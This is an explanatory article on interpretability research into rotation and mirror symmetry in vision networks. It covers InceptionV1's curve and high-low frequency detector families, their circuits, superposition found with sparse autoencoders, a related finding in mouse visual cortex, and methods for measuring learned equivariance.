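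In the fifth layer, high-low frequency detectors contribute most to neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 fifth-layer neurons with the largest total weights from these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. These neurons mostly don't distinguish which side has the fine texture. For example, the "fine on the left" and "fine on the right" detectors both strongly excite a vertical boundary detector. The high-low frequency family distinguishes orientations across all 360 degrees, but the next layer mostly treats opposite orientations alike by unioning over the two cases.

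Three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, contain similar families that cover the full circle. The detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The evidence is weaker for a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, for which the researchers list candidates for only three directions.

### The same pattern transposed

Other circuits use an oriented family to build a feature that has no orientation. In one, green-purple colour-contrast detectors combine into a neuron for a green centre with a purple surround. At the left edge of a green disc, the green lies to the right of the boundary, and at the top edge it lies below. The neuron can detect the disc by responding to the "green on the right" detector at the left of its window, the "green below" detector at the top, and so on round the edge.

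If the image rotates, each piece of the boundary moves to a new position and excites a different contrast detector. That detector has its positive weights at the new position, so the weighted sum stays the same. Detecting a purple centre with a green surround takes the same detectors, each with its positive weights on the opposite side of the window.

In a table with a column for each earlier neuron and a row for each later one, the rotated grids of the high-low circuit run down a column, while those of the centre-surround circuit run along a row. Swapping rows and columns in this way is called transposing the matrix.

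Sometimes the two circuits occur in direct succession. InceptionV1 first builds detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other. Their inputs respond to colour in general and to black and white, and respond mostly the same way at any orientation. The network then combines these oriented detectors into neurons that detect a black-and-white centre with a coloured surround, or the reverse. The oriented detectors let the network represent a spatial arrangement that neither of the original inputs could represent alone.

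Curve detectors combine in the same way. Curves that bend around a common centre excite circle detectors, while curves that face away from the centre excite "evolute" detectors. Circles and evolutes appear at several sizes, so these circuits combine rotation with the looser symmetry of scale.

### Circuits between two families

The simplest circuit between two families connects centre-surround detectors for different hues to a second set of centre-surround detectors in a later layer. Each later neuron receives excitation from the earlier neuron with the same hue and inhibition from those with slightly different hues. Weights between neurons with very different hues are close to zero.

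This arrangement sharpens the network's response to colour. In an invented example with six hues, the weight from an early neuron to a late one is 1 for the same hue, −0.3 for each neighbouring hue and 0 for the rest. A colour gives an activation of 1 in the best-matching early neuron and 0.5 in each of its two neighbours. The matching late neuron then receives 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.7, and each of its neighbours receives 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2. The circuit therefore raises the ratio of the best match to each neighbour from 2 to 3.5.

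The template for hue also changes with depth. In the earliest layers, inhibition comes from very different hues. By later layers, the network already separates those hues well, and inhibition comes mostly from similar ones. A template from one pair of layers therefore may not carry over to the next.

Olah and colleagues chose the neurons in this example because their weights were simple. Other neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. It is therefore unclear how well the simple pattern describes the remaining colour neurons.

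In the circuit from colour contrast to lines, colour-contrast detectors whose boundary runs along a line excite the detector for that line, and those whose boundary runs across it inhibit the detector. This is useful because a line is more likely to be a real boundary if the colours on its two sides differ. Both families of detectors are equivariant to rotation, but the circuit's output is invariant to hue because it doesn't matter which colours are involved.

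In an idealised network with six hues and orientations in steps of 36 degrees, 30 colour-contrast detectors feed five line detectors through 150 grids of weights. Hue does not affect the pattern of weights, so only the angle between the colour boundary and the line matters. That angle can be 0, 36, 72, 108 or 144 degrees, so five template grids are enough. Mirror symmetry pairs 36 with 144 and 72 with 108, which leaves three. A researcher would then need to understand what happens when the colour boundary runs along the line, at a slight angle to it, and at a steep angle to it. The reduction is less complete in the real network because its hues and angles are less evenly spaced.

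### From rotations to mirrored pairs

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotation families become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, probably because these layers detect parts of animals and objects. Curves and edges occur at every angle in photographs, but a dog is about as likely to face left as right and is seldom upside down. Symmetry is therefore less useful to researchers in these layers, since grouping features into mirrored pairs at most halves the number of templates to interpret.

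One pair of neurons detects a human beside an animal. The first neuron responds when the human is on the left. Human detectors excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right, while other neurons, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it from the left. The second neuron's weights are the mirror image of the first's.

The dog-head circuit spans four layers and is the main example of unioning over cases. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because it was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose labels include about a hundred dog breeds. The weights show in detail the workings of the left-facing and right-facing pathways described earlier.

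Each pathway responds to where the parts lie, as well as to the parts themselves. Olah and colleagues point to neurons that detect a head together with a neck. A right-facing neuron detects the head only on the side where a right-facing animal would have it, and its left-facing partner detects the head on the other side. Because the two pathways inhibit each other, the circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive "or", responding to either case but not to both together.

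The merging step also uses position, and its grids of weights for left-facing and right-facing heads are mirror images. Left-facing heads excite the final neuron in a region that extends from the centre of its window in one direction, and right-facing heads excite it in a region that extends in the other, so the snouts meet at the same point whichever way the dog is facing.

Olah also reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector from this circuit caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This is stronger evidence than resemblance between pictures, because it shows that the network depends on the neuron for the case the researchers had assigned to it. A complete test would also show that left-facing animals are largely unaffected, since removing any useful neuron might do some general damage.

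The two-pathway account is incomplete because detectors for eyes, fur and other parts of the head also connect to the later head detectors without passing through either pathway. Some of the final neurons' invariance to direction may come from these connections. The mirrored weights show that the network takes a union over the two directions, but not how much of the invariance this explains.

### How many neurons belong to families

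By mid-2020, according to Olah, the researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, they understood about 845 neurons there and about 2,150 elsewhere, or about a quarter of the rest of the network. These figures include all the neurons the researchers thought they understood, whether or not they belonged to a symmetric family.

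The researchers also sorted the neurons of the first five layers into groups according to what they detect, which allows a rough estimate of how many belong to families:

- In the first layer, 85% of the neurons fall into just two groups, detectors for lines and detectors for contrasting colours, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article on the classification. Both groups contain various orientations. That is about 54 of 64 neurons, and it is probably an upper estimate, since a neuron can belong to the group without being a clean copy of the others.
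- In the third layer, line detectors alone make up about a quarter of the 192 neurons. The layer also has small curves, colour contrasts and other features that come in several versions, so the full share must be higher.
- In the fourth layer, the fifteen high-low frequency detectors are 6% of 256 neurons. They are one family among many.
- In the fifth layer, the ten curve detectors are 2% of 480 neurons. Boundary detectors, oriented fur detectors and others add to this, but the layer also has many neurons that the researchers found hard to describe at all.

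The last three figures are minimums for particular features, so they don't show that symmetry declines from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of features in early vision seem to be equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. The first layer supports this claim. For the later layers, the claim rests on their impression from going through the neurons, and the minimums are too low to confirm it.

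Sorting neurons by eye adds further uncertainty. The researchers thought some of their groups were probably real and others were just convenient categories. They studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. Someone who expects rotated copies may also place a doubtful neuron in a family because the family has a gap. However, a network with rotation built in learned several of the same families, which is a good sign that those families don't just reflect the researchers' expectations.

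The holes in some families could exist because the network never learned those copies, or because it represents them in superposition, where a search of single neurons would miss them. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were missing from the family identified by hand. At least some of the irregularity in the original catalogue therefore came from looking at one neuron at a time.

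### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested that artificial networks might predict features that biologists had not yet found in brains. Some neuroscientists had told them high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. Finding a predicted feature in brains would be strong evidence that it is a natural solution to a problem of vision rather than a peculiarity of networks trained on ImageNet.

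The idea had a partial precedent. Neuroscientists already knew of cells in the macaque visual cortex that are sensitive to blur. To find out what such cells might be for, Entezari and Bair (2019) showed AlexNet simple shapes like those used in the animal experiments. A substantial number of its units were selective for blur, and a prominent group responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. Entezari and Bair suggested that these units could help separate objects in photographs.

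In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded from large numbers of neurons in the first area of the mouse cortex that processes vision. They trained models to predict each neuron's responses and used the models to synthesise sets of dissimilar images that should all excite the same neuron. They then showed the images to living mice to check the predictions. The procedure closely resembles feature visualisation with a reward for variety, but it is harder because the neuron is in an animal.

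The images revealed neurons whose receptive field has two parts. One part responds to a high-frequency texture and tolerates shifts in the texture's position, while the other responds to a fixed low-frequency pattern. In a University of Göttingen press release, co-author Andreas Tolias contrasted these neurons with the classic cells of visual neuroscience. The classic cells respond to edges defined by brightness, while these respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which are needed to separate an object from its background. Researchers had proposed the same purpose for the neurons in InceptionV1.

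This matches the prediction well, but not exactly. In InceptionV1, both sides of a high-low frequency detector respond to a general range of frequencies, whereas the low-frequency side of the mouse neurons responds best to a particular pattern. The two lines of research were also in contact. Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn in *Zoom In* for discussing connections between their work and neuroscience, and she co-wrote the mouse paper, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*. That contact might have influenced what the neuroscientists looked for, but it can't explain why the mouse neurons responded to the images.

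The match covers only the feature, not the symmetry of its circuit. To find the motif itself in the mouse, neuroscientists would have to show that the neurons form a family across orientations and that their incoming connections rotate with the orientation.

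## Curve detectors as a detailed test case

The Circuits researchers studied the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's fifth layer more closely than any other family of neurons. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether the neurons of a trained network detect anything a person could name. Most accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or faces. Curve detectors are only slightly more complex than edge detectors, so good evidence about them might persuade sceptics.

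Curves are also practical to study. A short program can draw one at any size and orientation, which is much harder with a dog's head. Only four layers lie between these neurons and the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the image. The neurons still need explaining, because InceptionV1's training rewarded correct labels for photographs and did not specifically reward detecting curves. The researchers expected to spend a week on the family but spent months.

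"Curve Detectors" aims to show that the neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany curves. It also aims to show that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that they have no unrelated function, and that together they cover every orientation.

### What makes a curve detector fire

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded variety. This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond equally strongly to two different things. But a visualisation shows only what activates a neuron most, so the neuron could still respond weakly to something else. The researchers therefore examined one detector, neuron 379, over its whole range of activations.

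Neuron 379 usually outputs zero, because its activation before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Its strongest activations come from images containing curves like the one in its visualisation. Weaker positive activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Activations near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves rotated by about 45 degrees. The most negative activations come from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees. If the neuron commonly had a second function, a cluster of unrelated images would have appeared somewhere in this range.

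Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one excited the neuron. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation. He used four labels: a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off) and an unrelated image. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many images that he had not labelled as curves in the right orientation or imperfect curves still made the neuron fire.

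Some of these were probably labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could not tell whether a faint curve was real. The researchers checked by calculating each earlier neuron's contribution (its activation times its weight). Pictures of these contributions showed subtle curves in many of the doubtful images. The same method showed that clocks, which are common among the neuron's strongest examples, excite it through their curves. But these pictures are weaker evidence than the blind labels. Many of the contributing neurons themselves detect curves and lines, so a picture of their contributions would tend to contain a curve even if noise had triggered them.

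Strong activations are also very rare, so counting images is a poor way to judge what the neuron does. The researchers therefore weighted each image by the size of its activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases, 200 in 1%, and 0 otherwise. The weak activations are nine times as common, but they add only 0.9 to the average output, while the strong ones add 2. By this measure, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that trigger the neuron by mistake. That is plausible, but the labels alone can't rule out a weak second function.

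To test the symmetry directly, the researchers next took photographs that excite one curve detector, rotated them step by step and recorded how the whole family responded. Each detector's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one detector stopped firing, the next one started. A family with f(gx) = g f(x) should behave this way. The result also shows that the detectors respond to rotated versions of the same thing, which is hard to establish from visualisations by eye.

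Rotating a photograph doesn't change how tightly its curves bend, so the researchers also drew curves with every combination of radius and orientation. The most effective of these simple drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The detectors responded to a wide range of radii, and the curve's colour and whether its shape was filled in made little difference.

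Each detector responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to gentle ones, because a tight curve turns through a larger angle over the same length. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels. If its radius is 30 pixels, it turns through 115 degrees, so parts of it match more detectors. A full circle contains every orientation of curve.

Even so, a straight edge with the right orientation activates a curve detector somewhat, so the neurons might respond to any shape with that orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A detector responded when either line ran along the curve it detects, and most strongly when the angle as a whole best matched that curve. They then rounded the corner in stages until the angle became a smooth arc. The detector's strongest response rose at each stage, so the neurons respond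 to curvature and not just to orientation.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in radius or orientation could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers saw the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the second layer. The family therefore follows rotation well over large turns but can respond erratically to very small ones.

### How earlier layers build the detectors

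The first layer mostly detects short edges and contrasting colours. Neurons in the second layer combine edges of similar orientation, including pairs with light and dark reversed, so that the exact position of the edge matters less. The third layer joins short edges into lines and tiny curves. These feed the early curve detectors in the fourth layer, and those feed the ten curve detectors in the fifth, along with line detectors. Throughout, a neuron that detects a longer shape receives positive weights from detectors of shorter pieces lying along it. The detectors at each stage also come in families of rotated copies.

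The five by five grids of weights between early and late curve detectors follow this rule closely. Early curves excite late ones of similar orientation along the arc and inhibit those of opposite orientation, and the grids rotate with the late detector. Olah and colleagues also point out that when an early detector is turned slightly relative to the late one, its positive weights are often stronger at one end of the arc. This makes sense because an arc changes direction along its length, so a slightly turned piece fits one end better than the other.

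The inhibition probably helps to clean up the signal. Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, an effect the researchers call an echo, while the fifth-layer detectors don't. Inhibition could remove the echo. Suppose a curve gives the matching early detector an activation of 1 and the opposite one an echo of 0.3, and the weights are 1 between equal orientations and −0.5 between opposite ones. The matching late detector receives 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The opposite one receives 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. These weights are invented, and each stands for a whole grid of weights, but their signs match those in the network.

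Curve detectors also respond to small lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Researchers have seen this "combing" in many vision networks, including some trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. Its cause is still unknown. It might help to detect spoked wheels, clock faces or fur, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the earlier layers. When the researchers used the family to trace outlines in photographs, combing added unwanted lines that stuck out from the edges. Since combing occurs across the family, one explanation would probably cover all ten detectors.

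### From curves to circles and evolutes

The circle and evolute detectors described earlier use the same curves on opposite sides. A curve that bulges to the right forms the right side of a circle but the left side of an evolute, which is shaped like ")(".

Call the grid from the right-bulging detector to the circle detector P(u), where u is a position relative to the centre. Number the curve detectors from 0 to 9, starting with this one, and let R be the rotation by 36 degrees. In an ideal network, the connections are

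W(j→circle) at Rʲu = P(u),

W(j→evolute) at Rʲu = P(−u).

The 20 grids therefore reduce to one template, which the researcher rotates for the circle and turns by a further 180 degrees for the evolute.

The pattern recurs in deeper layers. Olah and colleagues show that third-layer curves form a small circle in the fourth layer, fourth-layer curves form a medium evolute in the fifth, and fifth-layer curves form a large circle and a large evolute in the sixth. Neurons in later layers cover larger parts of the image, so a grid with the same arrangement forms a larger shape. But each scale has separate weights, which need not match exactly.

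The circuits also support the claim that the neurons detect curves. Besides circles and evolutes, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors detect spirals, S-shapes and three-dimensional curvature, all of which involve curves. If the detectors responded to something else that often occurs with curves, it would be odd for the next layer to arrange them so neatly into these shapes.

By the sixth layer, the family is harder to define. Neuron 406 there looks like a detector for upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles. Cups are usually upright, so it is less useful for the network to have such a neuron for every orientation.

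### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

A good explanation of the curve detectors should be detailed enough to build them from. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested theirs in *Curve Circuits* by building a small network that detects curves without any training. Olah had earlier described it as a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rewriting a program from an understanding of what it does, without copying its code. His small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, and he wrote it without looking up the values in the trained network.

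The design follows the sequence described above, from edges to lines and early curves and then to full curve detectors. Symmetry makes it manageable because a program can treat orientation as a setting. For a given orientation, the program can calculate the arc's direction at each position in the grid and give positive weights to the matching line or early curve detectors. Applying the same rule at other orientations produces the rest of the family. Without symmetry, the programmer would have to design each of the ten detectors separately, along with the detectors that feed them.

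*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, puts the curve circuit at about 50,000 parameters. In the hand-written version, a small program was enough to specify most of what the circuit does with shape, which suggests that symmetry does reduce how much has to be specified.

Cammarata and colleagues found that the hand-coded neurons approximate the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. According to *200 COP in MI*, putting the hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance. This is a harder test than the drawings because later layers must be able to use the replacements.

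The trained detectors respond to much the same curves whatever their colour or texture, but the copies were less robust to such changes. Cammarata's study of the earlier layers found that shape neurons gradually take in signals from neurons for texture and other surface properties, and the simple design leaves much of this out. Some of the weights that look like clutter next to the curve template may therefore help the network recognise curves in real photographs.

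The reimplementation shows that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves. It can't show by itself that InceptionV1 uses this method, because different weights can produce similar responses. The evidence that it does comes from the trained weights, where the researchers first found the pattern. Together, the two make a much stronger case than either alone.

### The missing curve detectors

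The ten detectors don't cover the circle of orientations evenly. Plots of the family's responses to drawn curves show two wide gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the opposite side. If rotating an image moves its curve into a gap, no detector responds fully. InceptionV1 also has "double curve" detectors, which help fill the gaps, but each responds to curves at two very different orientations, so its activation alone doesn't show which is present.

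The weights are also an incomplete explanation. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of the curve detectors' many smaller weights. They saw no sign that anything besides curves makes the detectors fire, and concluded that any other stimulus that does must be rare or have a weak effect. That conclusion is reasonable for the ten neurons, but it doesn't cover curve features that no single neuron represents.

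Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. Gorton trained one on the fifth-layer neurons that use five by five grids, where the known curve detectors are concentrated. Its dictionary had eight times as many features as the group had neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, with sampling that favoured large activations because most positions show background and produce little activity. In total, the autoencoder trained on five billion activations.

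Gorton then repeated the earlier test with drawn curves of many radii and orientations, comparing the dictionary features with the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve detectors, a useful check that the autoencoder could recover what researchers had already found. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations where no neuron did. Gorton calls the paper a very early report, plots only a selection of the new curve features and does not give a total. The results therefore establish that some detectors were missing from the catalogue, but not how many.

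A network can represent a curve without a dedicated neuron. Suppose neuron A responds to curves at 60 and 200 degrees, and neuron B responds to curves at 60 degrees and to fur. Neither responds only to curves at 60 degrees. But if both fire, the image probably contains such a curve, although a curve at 200 degrees together with fur would also make both fire. A researcher who looked at A and B separately would put neither in the family of curve detectors and record a gap at 60 degrees.

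One of the double curve detectors was a mixture of this kind. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features. Two each responded to a single orientation, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on feature activations. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. This supports the suspicion and suggests that the neuron combines two ordinary members of the curve family.

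Mixtures can also make a regular family look irregular. Gorton found a fifth-layer neuron that detects boundaries but prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. The neuron's apparent exception might therefore be a second feature that shares the neuron with a normal boundary detector. Part of the residual between a neuron and its template could come from this kind of superposition, even if the underlying features are quite regular.

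The lack of a neuron for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the feature. The number ten is also less fundamental than it seemed, because it is only the number of neurons that detect curves cleanly. The family of curve features is larger and may be spaced differently.

However, sparse autoencoders can't determine the exact number, because orientation is continuous and a larger dictionary may divide it more finely. Gorton's tests show that directions in the layer respond to the missing curves, but the tests don't trace the weights into those directions or show that later neurons use them. Researchers would need to check that the new features' incoming weights are rotated copies of the template to establish that these features belong to the same equivariant circuit. A later method, the group crosscoder, looks for rotated copies of features directly.

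Superposition could also account for some of the small weights that the researchers couldn't explain. Suppose a feature is represented by a unit vector spread equally across 16 neurons, so that its component on each neuron is 0.25. A connection of strength 1 from this feature to a later neuron can then consist of 16 weights of only 0.25, because 16 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. A researcher who kept only the largest weights in the circuit could therefore discard an important connection without noticing.

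## How equivariant trained vision models are when measured

The evidence from InceptionV1 covers one network, and researchers picked out its families by eye. To learn how common such symmetry is, they need a measure they can compute for every layer of many networks. The natural measure is the difference between f(gx) and g f(x), but computing it requires knowing how g acts on a hidden layer, which nobody knows in advance. For the curve detectors, g rotates each activation map and also moves it one place along the family, and researchers knew this only because they had already studied the family. Some measures estimate the action from data, some assume one, and some avoid specifying it, which is part of why their results differ.

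### Fitting the transformation

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimated the action from examples. For each transformation g, they looked for a matrix A and a list of constants b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b.

The same A and b have to work for every image x, and the rule has to be this simple, because otherwise any layer that keeps all the information in an image would pass the test. You could always get from f(x) to f(gx) by reconstructing the image, transforming it and running the layer again.

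If g only renumbers the features, each row of A has a single non-zero entry. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore limited the number of non-zero entries per row. Five entries per row gave the best predictions for HOG, an older hand-designed method that describes an image by the directions of its edges. For the early layers of AlexNet, 25 worked best. The best prediction of a transformed activation combined many others instead of copying one, although some of this mixing may only correct for misaligned pixel grids.

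The test of whether the fitted maps were good enough to use was to transform photographs, correct the activations of one AlexNet layer with the maps, and let the rest of the network classify the result. AlexNet's error rate on untransformed photographs was 43%.

| Layer corrected | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
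| 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

A correction at the first layer undid nearly all the damage from a quarter turn, while one at the fifth layer undid about two thirds. Left-right flips needed no correction because AlexNet had become almost invariant to them. By the fifth layer, over 99% of its channels were approximately invariant to a left-right flip, but only 22% to a quarter turn. (A channel is one neuron applied at every position, which produces a map of activations.)

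The results for the later layers are harder to interpret. From the third layer on, maps trained to restore correct classifications gave lower error rates than maps trained to reproduce the activations, even though they reproduced the activations less closely. A map trained on labels may do some of the classifying itself, so a low error rate doesn't prove that the original layer transforms in a simple way. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) also objects that the method needs a separate optimisation, handles only affine transformations and gives results that are hard to interpret.

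### Differentiating with respect to a transformation

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, assumed the action instead of fitting it. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t. Rotate the image, apply the network, and then rotate the output back. If the network is equivariant, the result doesn't depend on t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it changes:

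Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0.

The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the images, divided by the number of outputs, where Lf(x) is the Lie derivative. A classifier's output should stay the same when the image turns, so it doesn't need to be transformed back. If a turn of 0.01 radians changes a class score from 2.00 to 2.03, the derivative of that score is about 3.

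Derivatives obey the chain rule, which makes it possible to divide the error among the layers:

L(network) = Σᵢ Jᵢ Lfᵢ.

Here Lfᵢ is the error that layer i introduces, and Jᵢ describes how the later layers magnify or shrink a small change. Errors from different layers can cancel, so a large contribution from one layer doesn't always mean a large error at the end. For example, if one layer contributes 0.6 and another −0.4, the network's error is 0.2.

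Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. Suppose a row of eight pixels samples a striped pattern with six cycles. The samples are identical to those of a pattern with two cycles. If the stripes move slightly to the right, the sampled pattern moves three times as far to the left. Wagon wheels in a film can appear to turn backwards for a similar reason. Layers that skip positions cause aliasing because they make the grid coarser. A ReLU causes it too, because it puts sharp corners into a smooth wave, and these contain detail too fine for the grid.

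In convolutional networks, most of the error came from these two sources. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and exchange information between them, so they lack a convolutional network's built-in symmetry under shifts. Their largest source of error was the first step, which turns patches into activations. In ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which supports the view that aliasing is the common cause.

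The main comparison covered 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in this error. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than a blurring layer designed to prevent aliasing. Some of the helpful recipes had no obvious connection to symmetry. The learned symmetry was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on unfamiliar ones such as medical scans.

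These results concern the models' outputs. LEE is less suitable for finding families inside the models, because when applied to a hidden layer it usually assumes that g only rotates the activation maps. As an image rotates, different curve detectors respond in turn, and LEE therefore counts this orderly change as an error.

### Matching one channel with another

Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1 inspired Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, to automate the search for rotated copies. For a channel c, their score is

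Equivariance(c, g) = max over c′ of S( f(gx)_c , g f(x)_c′ ).

The equivariance score for channel c is the best match between its map for the transformed image and the maps that all the channels produced for the original image, once those maps are transformed the same way. After a quarter turn, for example, the map for horizontal lines should match the turned map for vertical lines. The invariance score compares channel c's map for the transformed image only with its own untransformed map for the original image. If equivariance is high and invariance is low, the layer probably represents different orientations in different channels.

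S is the Pearson correlation, which ignores the average level of each map. Cosine similarity is more common, but the average level affects it, so it tends to be higher in layers with larger activations, whatever their symmetry. In a test network, activation size had a correlation of 0.63 with the cosine-based score and 0.11 with the Pearson-based one.

The clearest evidence that networks learn rotated copies of features comes from training on handwritten digits. Bruintjes and colleagues trained networks on upright digits, on digits rotated by random quarter turns, and on rotated digits where the network also had to identify the rotation. In the early and middle layers, equivariance to rotation was much higher than invariance and about the same in all three cases. These layers therefore learned rotated copies of features even when every digit was upright, perhaps because the strokes of upright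 digits already run in many directions. Equivariance fell with depth until the last stage, where it began to depend on the training task.

Shifts gave a different pattern. Equivariance and invariance were nearly identical, so the networks didn't use separate channels for shifted versions of a feature. Three conditions of training and design affected the scores:

- **Data augmentation**, which means training on altered copies of the images. Random crops and RandAugment, a mixture of random distortions, raised equivariance to shifts in the middle and late layers. Left-right flips had no significant effect on it, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it in the middle layers.
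- **Capacity.** Making a network two, four or eight times as wide lowered its equivariance to shifts, though invariance at the end was similar. This fits the idea that a small network benefits more from orderly features.
- **Convolution.** Four convolutional networks had more equivariance to shifts and rotations in their early and middle layers than a vision transformer and a related network, MLP-Mixer.

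Across these six networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated somewhat with shift equivariance in the early and middle layers, and almost perfectly in the final layer. It correlated little with rotation equivariance before the final stages. Six networks are too few to separate the effect of equivariance from other differences in design.

The comparison with transformers concerns the networks' inner layers rather than their outputs, so it only appears to contradict Gruver and colleagues. Some networks with low rotation equivariance in the middle layers, including the vision transformer, had the highest in the final layer. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 showed the reverse. So the gap between the symmetry of outputs and the symmetry of inner layers also appears in large trained networks.

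Even this score is only a rough count of copies. Taking the best match favours layers with many channels, because more candidates produce more good matches by chance. The result on capacity goes against this bias, which makes it more convincing. Several channels can also share the same best match, so a high score doesn't establish a complete family. And the method works only for quarter turns. Even ten curve detectors spaced exactly 36 degrees apart would get less than a perfect score, because a quarter turn takes each one to a point halfway between two others.

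### Testing for equivariance without knowing the action

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, an October 2026 study, avoided specifying how the features should transform. If a layer is equivariant, its activations for the original image determine those for the transformed image, and the reverse. Normalised mutual information measures this:

NMI(X, Y) = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

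X and Y are the activations before and after the transformation, H is the uncertainty in each, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty in the other. A score of 1 is necessary for exact equivariance but not sufficient.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested this measure on all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels. A filter that treats all directions alike scored 1 for every quarter turn. A filter that detects left-right changes in brightness scored 0.195 for turns of 90 and 270 degrees, but 1 for 180 degrees, where its output turns with the image but changes sign. A measure that required the sign to stay the same would have given a large error for the 180-degree turn.

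With larger images, NMI becomes useless. If every image produces a different activation, each activation identifies its partner perfectly, even after the researchers shuffle the pairs. For real networks, they therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images, let K be the table of dot products between the activations of every two images, after subtracting the average activation. Let K′ be the same table for the transformed images. Then

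CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if the transformation leaves the pattern of similarities between images unchanged. This happens whenever the activations undergo any rotation, reflection or renumbering.

The study covered recognising images, colouring greyscale images, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress. The two physical tasks used both grids and point clouds. The image data came from CIFAR-10, STL-10 and MNIST-Font, and the researchers generated the physical data themselves. They used convolutional networks, UNets, vision transformers and simple perceptrons for grids, and perceptrons, multilayer perceptrons, PointNets and SetTransformers for points. None of the models had built-in rotational symmetry, and the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset ten times.

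Augmentation with rotations raised the final layer's CKA in most tasks. Colouring was the exception, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on texture rather than position. They plotted every layer's score throughout training but drew no general conclusion about which layers become equivariant first. The study supports the earlier finding that augmentation increases learned equivariance, and extends it beyond image recognition. It doesn't settle whether convolutional networks or transformers have more orderly layers.

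It also questions LEE. Schlesinger and colleagues compared the two measures on four networks for clouds of points, with lower numbers meaning more equivariance:

| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in rotational symmetry | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

LEE ranked the exactly equivariant network last because its features rotate, while LEE was calculated as if they should stay the same. The untrained network came first because its features hardly respond to the input. This is less of a problem for the 410 classifiers, because they were all trained and their outputs should stay the same.

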